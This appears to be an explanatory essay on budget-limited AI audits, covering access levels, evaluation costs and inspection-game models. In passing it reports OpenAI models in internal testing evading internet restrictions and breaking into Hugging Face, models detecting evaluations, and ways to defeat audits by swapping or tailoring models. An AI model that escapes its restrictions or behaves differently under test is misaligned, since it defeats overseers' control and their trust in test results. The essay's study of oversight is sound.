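# Budget-limited AI audits and the neglect of systems that are costly to evaluate

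## The argument that limited budgets leave costly AI systems unaudited

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer examines an AI system, or the company that developed it, against a stated standard or question. The question can be narrow, such as whether a hiring tool scores men and women differently, or broad, such as whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators, who choose and carry out the audits, have limited money, staff time and computing power, and some AI systems take far more of these to test seriously than others. A graduate student can download a small language model and test it in an afternoon. Thoroughly examining a leading company's newest model can occupy a team for months and requires the company's cooperation throughout.

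The neglect argument is the worry that evaluators will spend their budgets on systems that are cheap to examine and leave the expensive ones, which may also be the dangerous ones, unaudited.

### Who audits, and at whose expense

The word "audit" has stricter and looser meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside checks based on deep access to a company's non-public information, and judges that this did not yet exist at the end of 2025. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that work by academics, journalists and non-profits is not conventionally called auditing either, although it has exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems. A looser meaning that includes such work is more useful for a question about budgets, since all these groups have to choose targets and find the means to examine them. In this looser sense,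 auditing includes model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, as well as reading internal documents, interviewing staff and checking security.

Evaluators include regulators and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have tested models before release. University groups publish their own tests, and non-profits such as METR specialise in leading models. Commercial firms have also entered the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

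The neglect argument applies mainly to evaluators that choose their own targets and pay for audits from a budget that someone else has fixed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the developer hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. The argument applies less to external auditors, because they examine the client that hired them and can earn a larger fee for a more demanding audit.

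Illinois, by contrast, puts the burden on the developer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. From January 2028, companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must retain an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the act, including its requirement that the developer follow its own published safety framework. This is separate from the question of how thoroughly the models themselves must be tested.

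### What outsiders can examine

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. If the developer publishes this file for others to download and run, the model is open-weight. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, or not at all. Companies use some closed models only internally, to write code or do research, and outsiders may not know these models exist.

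*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what an evaluator can do at each level of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and intermediate calculations, and train it further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. An evaluator with only black-box access has to guess which of an enormous number of possible inputs will reveal a fault. With white-box access, they can use the model's internal calculations to search for these inputs, or train the model a little further to see whether its refusals hide a harmful ability. The paper adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers a model's training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

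Anyone with enough hardware can get white-box access to an open-weight model, but the developer can still withhold the outside-the-box material. Ordinary customers of a closed model get imperfect black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that guardrails on the public service can hide the model's capabilities, and that query limits can leave too few results for statistical confidence.

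Developers sometimes grant more access by private agreement. For METR's (2026) tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a variant with the guardrails off and let METR read the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Companies have reasons for caution. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

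Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only as far as the company allows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside tests often came shortly before public release, while some of the worst risks may arise long before then, during internal use. In 2026, for example, OpenAI models in internal testing got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices but could not query the model involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed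 in advance.

### Coverage, depth and the three premises

Coverage is the share of systems that receive any audit, and depth is how thoroughly the evaluator examines each system it audits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of depth, called "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, although nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Each step up tends to cost more because the auditor takes less on trust and checks more directly, so more depth generally means less coverage on a fixed budget.

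The neglect argument needs three premises.

1. *Cost.* The cost of an audit varies widely between systems, and large or closed systems cost the most.
2. *Preference.* An evaluator with a fixed budget will favour cheap systems.
3. *Risk.* The systems that escape audit carry more risk, because they operate on a larger scale or because their developers comply less.

If all three hold, auditors look least closely at the systems where auditing would do the most good. But none of the three is obviously true, and each is more complicated than it seems.

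The cost premise groups large systems with closed ones, but a system can be one without being the other. Auditing a very large open-weight model takes a lot of expensive hardware but doesn't require anyone's permission. A modest closed model costs little to query, but its internals may be impossible to inspect. Goyal and colleagues also find that access, data and computing power can partly substitute for one another, so the cost of an audit depends on the question and the method as well as on the system. Audit cost includes the effort of getting access, but no budget can secure that access if the company refuses.

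Whether evaluators prefer systems that are cheap to test depends on their goals. An evaluator that wants to publish many reports, or fill a public table of results, will choose cheap systems. But one that wants to avert as much harm as possible will compare the harm averted with the money spent, and an expensive system can rank first on that measure. The desire for attention may also lead evaluators to expensive systems, since tests of famous models make news more often than tests of obscure ones.

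The risk premise is plausible. A fault in a system with hundreds of millions of users can hurt more people than the same fault in a research prototype, and Brundage and colleagues argue that the risks of the most capable systems are the least understood because they are new. But systems that are cheap to audit can also cause harm. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety measures. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can attempt this, and the original developer cannot stop them.

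The part of the premise about compliance is less clear, because the causation could run in either direction. Developers might grow careless because nobody checks their systems, or developers with something to hide might make their systems hard to check. More frequent audits would help with carelessness. If developers are concealing something, difficulty getting access is already a warning sign, and the remedy is more about better access than more frequent audits.

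### Whether neglect happens, whether it is a mistake, and whether it matters to developers

Suppose a public institute can afford either fifty tests of small downloadable models or one deep examination of a leading closed model this year, and it chooses the fifty tests. The deep examination is realistic enough. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to study only whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

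Records of who tested what show that the institute left the leading model alone, but it is much harder to say whether it chose badly. If every small test averts the same amount of harm, the deep examination is the better use of the money only if it averts more than fifty times as much. It might, but the examiners might also spend their four months and miss the fault. Strictly, neglect means auditing a system less than its risk warrants, regardless of cost. The institute may therefore be neglecting the leading model while still making the best possible use of its money, in which case the complaint should go to whoever set the budget.

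The developer of the leading model may or may not behave differently because no audit is coming. To do so, it must have some idea of the odds of an audit, something to gain by cutting corners, and no other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits or nervous customers. In inspection games, which are mathematical models where one side decides whether to check and the other whether to comply, violating the rules becomes the better choice when the probability of an audit falls below a certain threshold. We cannot tell which side of that threshold a developer is on just by counting audits.

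### No audit, a shallow audit, or too little for the risk

The institute's choice left a system with no audit at all, which is the plainest form of neglect. The institute could have added the leading model to its list at little expense by spending a day sending prompts to the public service and publishing the results. In a table of audited systems, that shallow audit would look the same as one that took six people four months. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that evaluators who run fewer tests because of limited resources draw conclusions only about what they assessed. An evaluator that ignores this advice may do more harm than one that doesn't audit the system, because the developer can then point to a clean report.

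Audits can be shallow because of limits on access that a bigger budget for evaluators would not change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations would work inside the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

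Neglect can also occur when every audit is competent. If the institute spends the same careful two weeks on every model on its list, and the leading model carries most of the risk, that model receives too little scrutiny. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in US government agencies, proposes matching scrutiny to impact, with more for systems that affect many people or shape high-stakes decisions and less for routine office software. To apply such a rule, an evaluator needs to estimate each system's risk before the audit, but providing a good estimate is often the purpose of the audit.

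### What older inspectorates can teach

Evidence about deep AI audits is very recent. The first embedded assessment of a leading developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Tax authorities and workplace safety regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. They have a fixed budget and far more potential targets than inspectors, and some targets, such as a multinational company or a chemical plant, take much more work than others.

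They also choose some of their targets at random. An inspectorate that visits only the firms it suspects learns how often those firms break the rules, but almost nothing about the rest. Random selection shows how common violations are among firms it would normally have left alone. It also allows a fair comparison between inspected firms and similar uninspected ones, which the inspectorate can use to estimate what inspections change.

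The comparison between tax audits and AI audits is weak in some places. A tax authority can draw conclusions from a great many returns, but so few companies build leading AI models that one unusual developer can distort any average. A tax inspector can also check a return against the tax code, whereas Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) contrasts the field with aerospace, where audits follow a strict structure. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to say what counts as a violation, let alone how often violations occur.

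Legal power may be the biggest difference. Charnock and colleagues cite US laws under which officials inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site. For AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to write parts of it into law. A safety inspectorate that skips a large factory does so because of its budget. An AI evaluator may skip a large developer for the same reason or because the developer refused access, and a list of completed audits doesn't show which.

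## What makes an AI system costly to evaluate

The most visible cost of testing an AI system is computing. An evaluator either rents processors to run the model or pays a provider to run it and sends requests through an API, a connection between programs. API providers charge for each token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, in both the input and the output. A single question and answer costs almost nothing. Testing an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, costs far more because one attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

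Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, added up these charges for nine models on nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on navigating websites, averaged over $450. Token prices also varied by model. A million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affected the cost. On Online Mind2Web, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

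The cost of testing a model depends on the benchmark. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles June 2026 figures for a single pass through five agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude 5 cost $715, GPT-5.5 cost $760 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $935. On a related benchmark that includes images, the order was reversed, with Gemini at $641, GPT-5.5 at $1,453 and Claude at $2,270. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Claude cost more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5.

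### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines past API prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. It estimates that between April 2024 and November 2025 the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year. Both can happen because the newest models do much more computing for each answer. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before. Across all the models in the paper's data, the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

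The exact rate of increase is uncertain because the trend rests on a handful of record-holding models per benchmark, but other figures also suggest that costs are rising. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from early 2025, reports what Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, spent on testing. It paid $109 to test GPT-4o and $2,767 to test o1, an early model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In June 2026, The Decoder put the cost of running the company's full main test suite on Claude Fable 5 at $9,940. The suite had changed by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

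Because of these trends, an evaluator who can't afford to test a leading model this year can probably afford to test an equally capable one in a year or two. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, guessed that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, while each new capability would soon become cheap to use. But if evaluators wait until they can afford to test a capability, everyone else will be able to afford it too, including people who want to misuse it.

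Evaluators also have no natural point at which to stop spending, because an agent's score generally rises with the money spent on each attempt, though with diminishing returns. METR (2026) describes the usual practice as reporting the score at one fixed level of spending. This is reasonable for comparing products but less reassuring in a test for dangerous abilities. A model that fails to break into a computer on a budget of $10 per attempt might succeed on $1,000, and a determined attacker might pay that.

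### Repeated runs, new tasks and expert labour

Most of these figures are for a single run, and agents' results vary from run to run. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks from the construction industry, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts but completed only 38% of the tasks in all five of five attempts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would have raised the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs, so greater precision quickly becomes expensive.

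Repeating an evaluation is much less expensive on cheap models. Running all forty CFAgentBench tasks five times cost $0.78 to $2.98 for each open-weight model. The same number of tokens would have cost $12 to $57 at the list prices of Anthropic's closed models.

Writing the tasks also costs money, and tasks hard enough for the best models can cost more to write than to run. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten of them would cost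 at least twelve times as much as the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One leading AI company dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

This kind of cost depends on a system's capability and only indirectly on its size. Existing benchmarks are good enough for weak models, but they stop being informative once every strong model scores 95%. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that such scores may also mean that companies are training on the benchmark. However, an evaluator can spread the cost of a new benchmark over every model it tests until that benchmark also stops being informative.

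Expert labour is the other large cost. To set a human baseline for RE-Bench, its set of seven research-engineering problems, METR collected 71 attempts by experts of up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours of specialist time before anyone tests a model. PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. Hugging Face estimates that one full PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500, including the fees for a second model that does the grading. Setting up an existing benchmark could take one person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the task.

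People also have to check that the results are valid. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a set of runs on a customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the results because their analysis of the logs showed that the scaffold's instructions contained some of the benchmark's own examples.

Labour probably costs more than everything else in a deep audit. Apollo Research's plan to place six people inside OpenAI for four months amounts to two person-years of skilled work. Paying a researcher for two years costs several times the $40,000 that Kapoor and colleagues spent on computing.

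### Time and permission

Testers told Axios that they were getting much less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single API endpoint (the address a program sends its requests to) with other testers. The developer had capped the number of requests, so they soon hit the limit and couldn't run large tests in the time available.

Evaluators can sometimes pay for faster service. When Artificial Analysis (2025) tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking, the full suite cost $356 on the developer's standard service and $1,172 on a faster one. Producing the 140 million tokens the model used one after another would take around 200 days at the standard service's speed of about 8 tokens per second, and about a month at the faster service's 50 tokens per second. Evaluators avoid this delay by sending many requests at once, but a strict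 cap on requests prevents that regardless of their budget.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows and limited access are "downstream" of a more basic problem. Companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This has no set price, but an evaluator must spend staff time on negotiation and accept restrictions on what it may publish. It may also become reluctant to ask awkward questions, though that reluctance would be very hard to measure.

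Researchers who study online platforms have faced the same problem for longer. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which companies repeatedly delayed access to data or never provided it, and another in which the data contained errors that undermined published research. The law required some of that access, so a legal right to information may shorten negotiations without removing the need for them.

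### Size and closure

Size and closure make an audit expensive in different ways, but neither reliably makes it expensive to send a model questions.

Figures published by Artificial Analysis (2026) in July show that a model's size is only loosely connected to the cost of evaluating it. The figures give the average cost per task of running its evaluation suite. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, cost $0.04 per task, while GLM-5.2, also open-weight and less than half the size, cost $0.32. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, cost $0.94, almost as much as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04.

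The cost of evaluating an AI model depends on more than its size. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. Some models also generate far more text than others before they answer. Finally, sellers set their own prices. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, charged $4 per million output tokens for one version and $15 for the next.

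Closed models can also be cheap to query. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.68 for the open-weight GLM-5.3, which had nearly the same score.

An API, however, gives an evaluator only black-box access, even when the model behind it is open-weight. To inspect the internals or train the model further, the evaluator has to run it on hardware the evaluator controls, which costs more for larger models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in a format that takes half a byte per parameter, so the weights alone fill about 500 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, a common processor for this work, holds 80 gigabytes, so the evaluator needs at least seven and in practice would rent a server with eight. At the $2.50 per processor-hour that Hugging Face assumes, the server costs $20 an hour, or about $3,400 a week. Kimi K3 is nearly three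 times as large, and further training usually takes several times as much memory as running a model.

A government institute could pay this much, though a student would struggle to. The money also buys unusually complete access, because the evaluator can examine every parameter, repeat any experiment, and keep a copy of the system that the developer can't change.

### What queries cannot establish

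Closure matters to an evaluator because sending a system questions is not enough to evaluate it. The case against relying on questions comes mainly from Casper and colleagues, who in 2024 set out what black-box access leaves uncertain. Because evaluators have to guess which inputs to try, they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Evaluators also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model itself refused or a separate filter stopped the answer. The difference matters because the filter would not restrict a thief who stole the model's weights. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle the matter, because language models' explanations often differ from how they reached the answer.

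These limits matter most when the tests find no problem and somebody wants to conclude that none exists. If a model instead gives working instructions for a cyberattack, the evaluator has shown that it can, and white-box access would add little.

Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an API endpoint without notice, so an evaluator may test one model while the public uses another. Chan told Axios that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, so evaluators have to work out how a model would behave if it did not detect the test.

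A developer might also deliberately change its model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cleverly chosen questions can prevent this. In the paper's set-up, an auditor questions a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and records its answers to find out whether it treats two groups equally. The developer may then switch to a different model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to those questions, since the auditor could repeat them to check.

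Suppose a model decides on loans for 10,000 possible applicants, half of them men and half women. The auditor asks about 500 of each and finds that the model approves 50% of both groups. The company then switches to a model that keeps those 1,000 answers but approves all the other men and rejects all the other women. The new model approves 95% of men and 5% of women, but every answer the auditor can check is still the same.

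Choosing the 1,000 applicants more cleverly would not help if the company's model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, because the auditor could learn nothing from one applicant's result about how the model might later treat another. Godinot and colleagues proved that for such high-capacity models, no way of choosing questions gives better protection than picking them at random, even if the auditor bases each question on earlier answers. The same holds if the model can reproduce any pattern with a limited error rate. With a simpler model, such as one that applies a single income cut-off, a few well-chosen questions could determine all the other decisions.

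The switch in the loan example is extreme, and a lender that made such decisions would lose money. But in *Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?*, a plain-language summary of their research, Godinot, Tredan and Taïani (2024) report that for most of the model types they tested, a company could pass the audit and then switch with very little loss of accuracy. They also found that a company could make an audit easier to manipulate just by increasing the model's capacity, for example by adding neurons.

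The proof covers only yes-or-no decisions and measures of equal treatment between two groups, and the experiments used fairly simple models of tabular data, so the result doesn't establish anything about whether a chatbot can help make a weapon. Random questions still give a fair estimate of how the model behaved on the day of the audit, and asking more of them leaves less room for a later change. But in this setting, the proof rules out saving money through clever questions when the model is large and the developer keeps control of it. An evaluator that has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't have this problem with its own copy, although a company that offers the same model as a service could still alter what it serves.

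A company that recognises the auditor's questions doesn't need a second model. In the 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues calculate that a company could hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers out of 400, if the questions are divided equally between two groups. The auditor might already know the true answers to some questions, perhaps from asking them earlier as an ordinary customer. By their formula, if the company can't tell these questions from the rest, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching the deception with 20 of them and about a 39% chance with 100.

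Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for fraudulent ads in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found, without introducing systematic checks on advertisers. Each search took the regulators little effort, but they learned very little from the results about how many fraudulent ads people were seeing.

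### Which cost dominates

The table shows the main obstacle to a thorough audit for each of four kinds of system. "Large" here means near the frontier in both size and ability, although the two don't always go together.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Staff time to build tests and interpret the results; computing costs little | Permission to look inside; queries cost little |
| Large | Hardware to run, inspect and further train the model, along with harder tests | Permission and time before release, then expert labour; query charges are often high but still a small part of a deep audit |

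The cost premise is that audit costs vary widely and that large or closed systems cost the most. The first part is clearly true. Hugging Face lists runs of a single coding benchmark at anywhere between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model and scaffold. The second part is true of leading closed models, which tend to have high query charges and need the hardest tests, and which outsiders can examine closely only with the developer's help. But size alone does not make a system costly to evaluate, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows, and neither does being closed if the evaluator only wants to ask questions.

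Whether some systems cost much more to evaluate than others also depends on how deep the audit goes. For an evaluator that runs standard benchmarks, API charges are a large part of the budget, and the difference between $0.04 and $1.04 per task could easily decide which models it tests. For an evaluator that has a team study a single model for months, that difference is minor, and salaries are similar whichever model the team studies. At that depth, the systems differ in whether their developers will give the team access. Treating a refusal as a very high cost correctly predicts that the audit won't happen, but wrongly suggests that a bigger budget would change this.

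## The inspection game between one evaluator and one developer

An evaluator may have reason to audit a system even when the audit is expensive. If the developer expects no audit, it may start to cut corners, which makes an audit more likely to find something that justifies the expense. Game theorists have used inspection games to study this kind of interaction since the 1960s. In AI auditing, the evaluator is the inspector and the developer is the inspectee.

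Inspection games began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how an inspector should use its inspections when there are more events than it can check. One example was a ban on nuclear tests, under which any tremor might be an earthquake or a secret explosion. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, surveyed the field, which had by then been applied to financial auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. They treat an inspection as a statistical test in which an inspectee with something to hide can manipulate the data.

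### Payoffs and equilibrium

In the simplest version, one evaluator decides whether to audit and one developer decides whether to comply. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice. A developer that complies gains and loses nothing. A developer that violates gains b, perhaps the money it saves by skipping safety tests, and pays a penalty F if an audit detects the violation. An audit costs the evaluator c and detects a violation with probability d. Detection averts a harm H. The table gives the average payoffs.

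| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator audits | Evaluator: −c; developer: 0 | Evaluator: −c − (1 − d)H; developer: b − dF |
| Evaluator does not audit | Evaluator: 0; developer: 0 | Evaluator: −H; developer: b |

The game has no stable outcome in which both sides make a definite choice. A developer that is sure of an audit will comply, but auditing a compliant developer wastes money, so the evaluator will stop. The developer will then violate the rules, and the evaluator will want to audit again. In the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, the evaluator audits and the developer violates, each with some probability.

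To find these probabilities, suppose the evaluator audits with probability p. A developer that violates gains b for certain. It pays F with probability pd, because an audit has to take place and also has to succeed. Its average payoff is therefore b − pdF, while complying pays zero. The two are equal when

p* = b/(dF).

This is the deterrence threshold. At any lower audit probability violating pays, and at any higher one it doesn't.

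Now suppose the developer violates with probability q. An audit costs c for certain and averts H with probability qd, so it is worth its price when qdH is greater than c. The evaluator has no preference either way when

q* = c/(dH).

If the developer violated more often than q*, the evaluator would always audit, and the developer would do better to comply. If it violated less often, the evaluator would never audit, and the developer would do better to violate. Only p* and q* together give neither side a reason to change. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) derives the same equilibrium in slightly different notation as the starting point for a longer model.

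The formulas hold only if b is less than dF and c is less than dH. If b is greater than dF, the developer violates even when it knows an audit is coming. If c is greater than dH, an audit costs more than it averts on average, even when a violation is certain, so the evaluator never audits and the developer always violates.

### How cost affects audits and violations

The audit cost c does not appear in the formula for p*, so the audit probability stays the same as c rises, until c reaches dH and audits stop altogether. Below that threshold, a higher cost raises the violation probability instead. If the cost doubles, an audit is worth paying for only if a violation is twice as likely as before, so in equilibrium the developer violates twice as often.

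If audits averted no harm, the expected harm from violations would be q* times H, which equals c/d. H cancels out because the evaluator is readier to audit when violations are more harmful, and the developer violates less often in exact proportion. Audits avert a share b/F of this harm, but the evaluator spends exactly as much on audits as the harm they avert, so its total expected loss, counting both harm and audit spending, is also c/d.

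Two hypothetical systems show how this works, one small and open and the other large and closed. The second therefore costs more to audit, and limited access makes the audit more likely to miss a violation.

| | Small open system | Large closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit cost (c) | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Detection probability (d) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Harm (H) | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Gain from violating (b) | $100,000 | $1 million |
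| Penalty (F) | $1 million | $5 million |
| Audit probability (p*) | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Violation probability (q*) | 0.0125 | 0.08 |
| Expected harm (c/d) | $6,250 | $400,000 |

For the large system, p* is $1 million divided by half of $5 million, or 0.4, and q* is $200,000 divided by half of $5 million, or 0.08.

The evaluator audits the large system more than three times as often as the small one, although each audit costs forty times as much. It has to, because the large developer's penalty is only five times its gain instead of ten times, and an audit is less likely to catch it. This contradicts the premise that evaluators favour cheap systems, at least for an evaluator that weighs cost against harm and can afford both audits. (Dividing one budget among many systems is a harder problem.)

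Even so, the large system's developer violates more than six times as often, and the expected harm is 64 times as high. The difference in expected harm comes entirely from the higher audit cost and the lower chance of detection, not from the greater harm of each violation. Someone who only counted audits would conclude that the large system was getting plenty of attention.

If fuller access raised the detection probability d for the large system from 0.5 to 0.8, p* would fall to 0.25, q* to 0.05 and expected harm to $250,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar case for better detection in data-protection audits. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. The book recommends raising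 the detection rate rather than adding auditors, because automated checks can raise it at almost no extra cost. This is less true of AI models, because better detection often depends on access that only the developer can grant.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce violations

The penalty F affects only the audit probability p*. If the large developer's penalty doubles to $10 million, p* halves to 0.2, and the developer still violates 8% of the time. The evaluator spends less on audits but also catches fewer violations, so the harm from undetected violations rises from $320,000 to $360,000.

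*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the political scientist George Tsebelis with introducing the game to expose what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent as part of nature. A driver makes this mistake by treating the chance of a speed check as fixed, like the chance of rain, when the police adjust their checks to how people drive.

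Laboratory evidence supports only half of this result. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) gave 196 people at the University of Leipzig the roles of potential thieves and inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from a theft and, if caught, lost 6 points under a mild penalty or 25 under a harsh one. The formulas predicted that inspectors would check 83% of the time under the mild penalty and 20% under the harsh one, with thefts at 50% under both. The harsh penalty reduced inspections by less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't reason as strategically as the theory requires. An AI company with lawyers and years of dealings with its evaluators might reason more strategically than volunteers playing for a few euros.

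Ishikawa and Fontanari also find that large penalties can deter violations, but through a different mechanism. In their simulations, players copy peers who are doing better, and violations tend to die out when penalties are large. The same happens when penalties are barely above the gain from a violation, while intermediate penalties work worst. When inspectors are extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stops mattering. Imitation of peers probably describes motorists better than the handful of companies that build leading AI models.

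Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use the game to train two language models, one that writes code and another that looks for bugs in it. In their equilibrium too, a larger penalty reduces auditing and leaves misbehaviour unchanged. But they show that models don't reliably settle at this equilibrium during training, so they kept adjusting the rewards as training went on. This reduced by as much as 52% the wrong answers that the code-writing model submitted when it could have abstained.

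### Announcing the audit probability

The evaluator does much better if it can announce an audit probability in advance and be sure that the developer believes it. Suppose it commits to auditing the large system with a probability of 0.41, just above the threshold. Violating would then lose the developer $25,000 on average, so it complies. The evaluator's only expected cost is $82,000 for audits, compared with an expected loss of $400,000 without commitment. For the small system, committing to a probability of 0.13 reduces the expected loss from $6,250 to $650. The evaluator audits about as often as before, but the developer no longer has a reason to violate.

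Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result and traces it to Michael Maschler's 1966 work. Commitment also restores the usual role of penalties. If F for the large system doubles, an audit probability just above 0.2 deters the developer, and the evaluator's costs halve.

Commitment matters most when audits are very expensive. Suppose an audit of the large system cost $3 million. Even if the developer were certain to violate, the audit would avert only $2.5 million of harm on average, so without commitment the evaluator would never audit. But if the evaluator could credibly commit to auditing with probability 0.41, it would spend $1.23 million on average and prevent $5 million of harm by deterring the violation. An evaluator that judges audits only by what they find will therefore fail to audit some systems where deterrence would well justify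 the cost.

The announcement is hard to make credible. Once the developer complies, auditing the large system would cost $200,000 and find nothing, so the evaluator is tempted to skip it. A developer that foresees this will go back to violating. Von Stengel suggests deciding when to inspect with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probability can be verified. An AI evaluator could draw its targets in public, or a law could fix the audit rate.

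The evaluator also needs enough money to keep inspecting. Von Stengel studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, facing an inspectee that can count the inspections used. If the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the inspectee behaves legally while any inspections remain and violates as often as it can after the last one. With two periods, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain from violating, the inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If it inspects in the first period, the inspectee can safely violate in the second.

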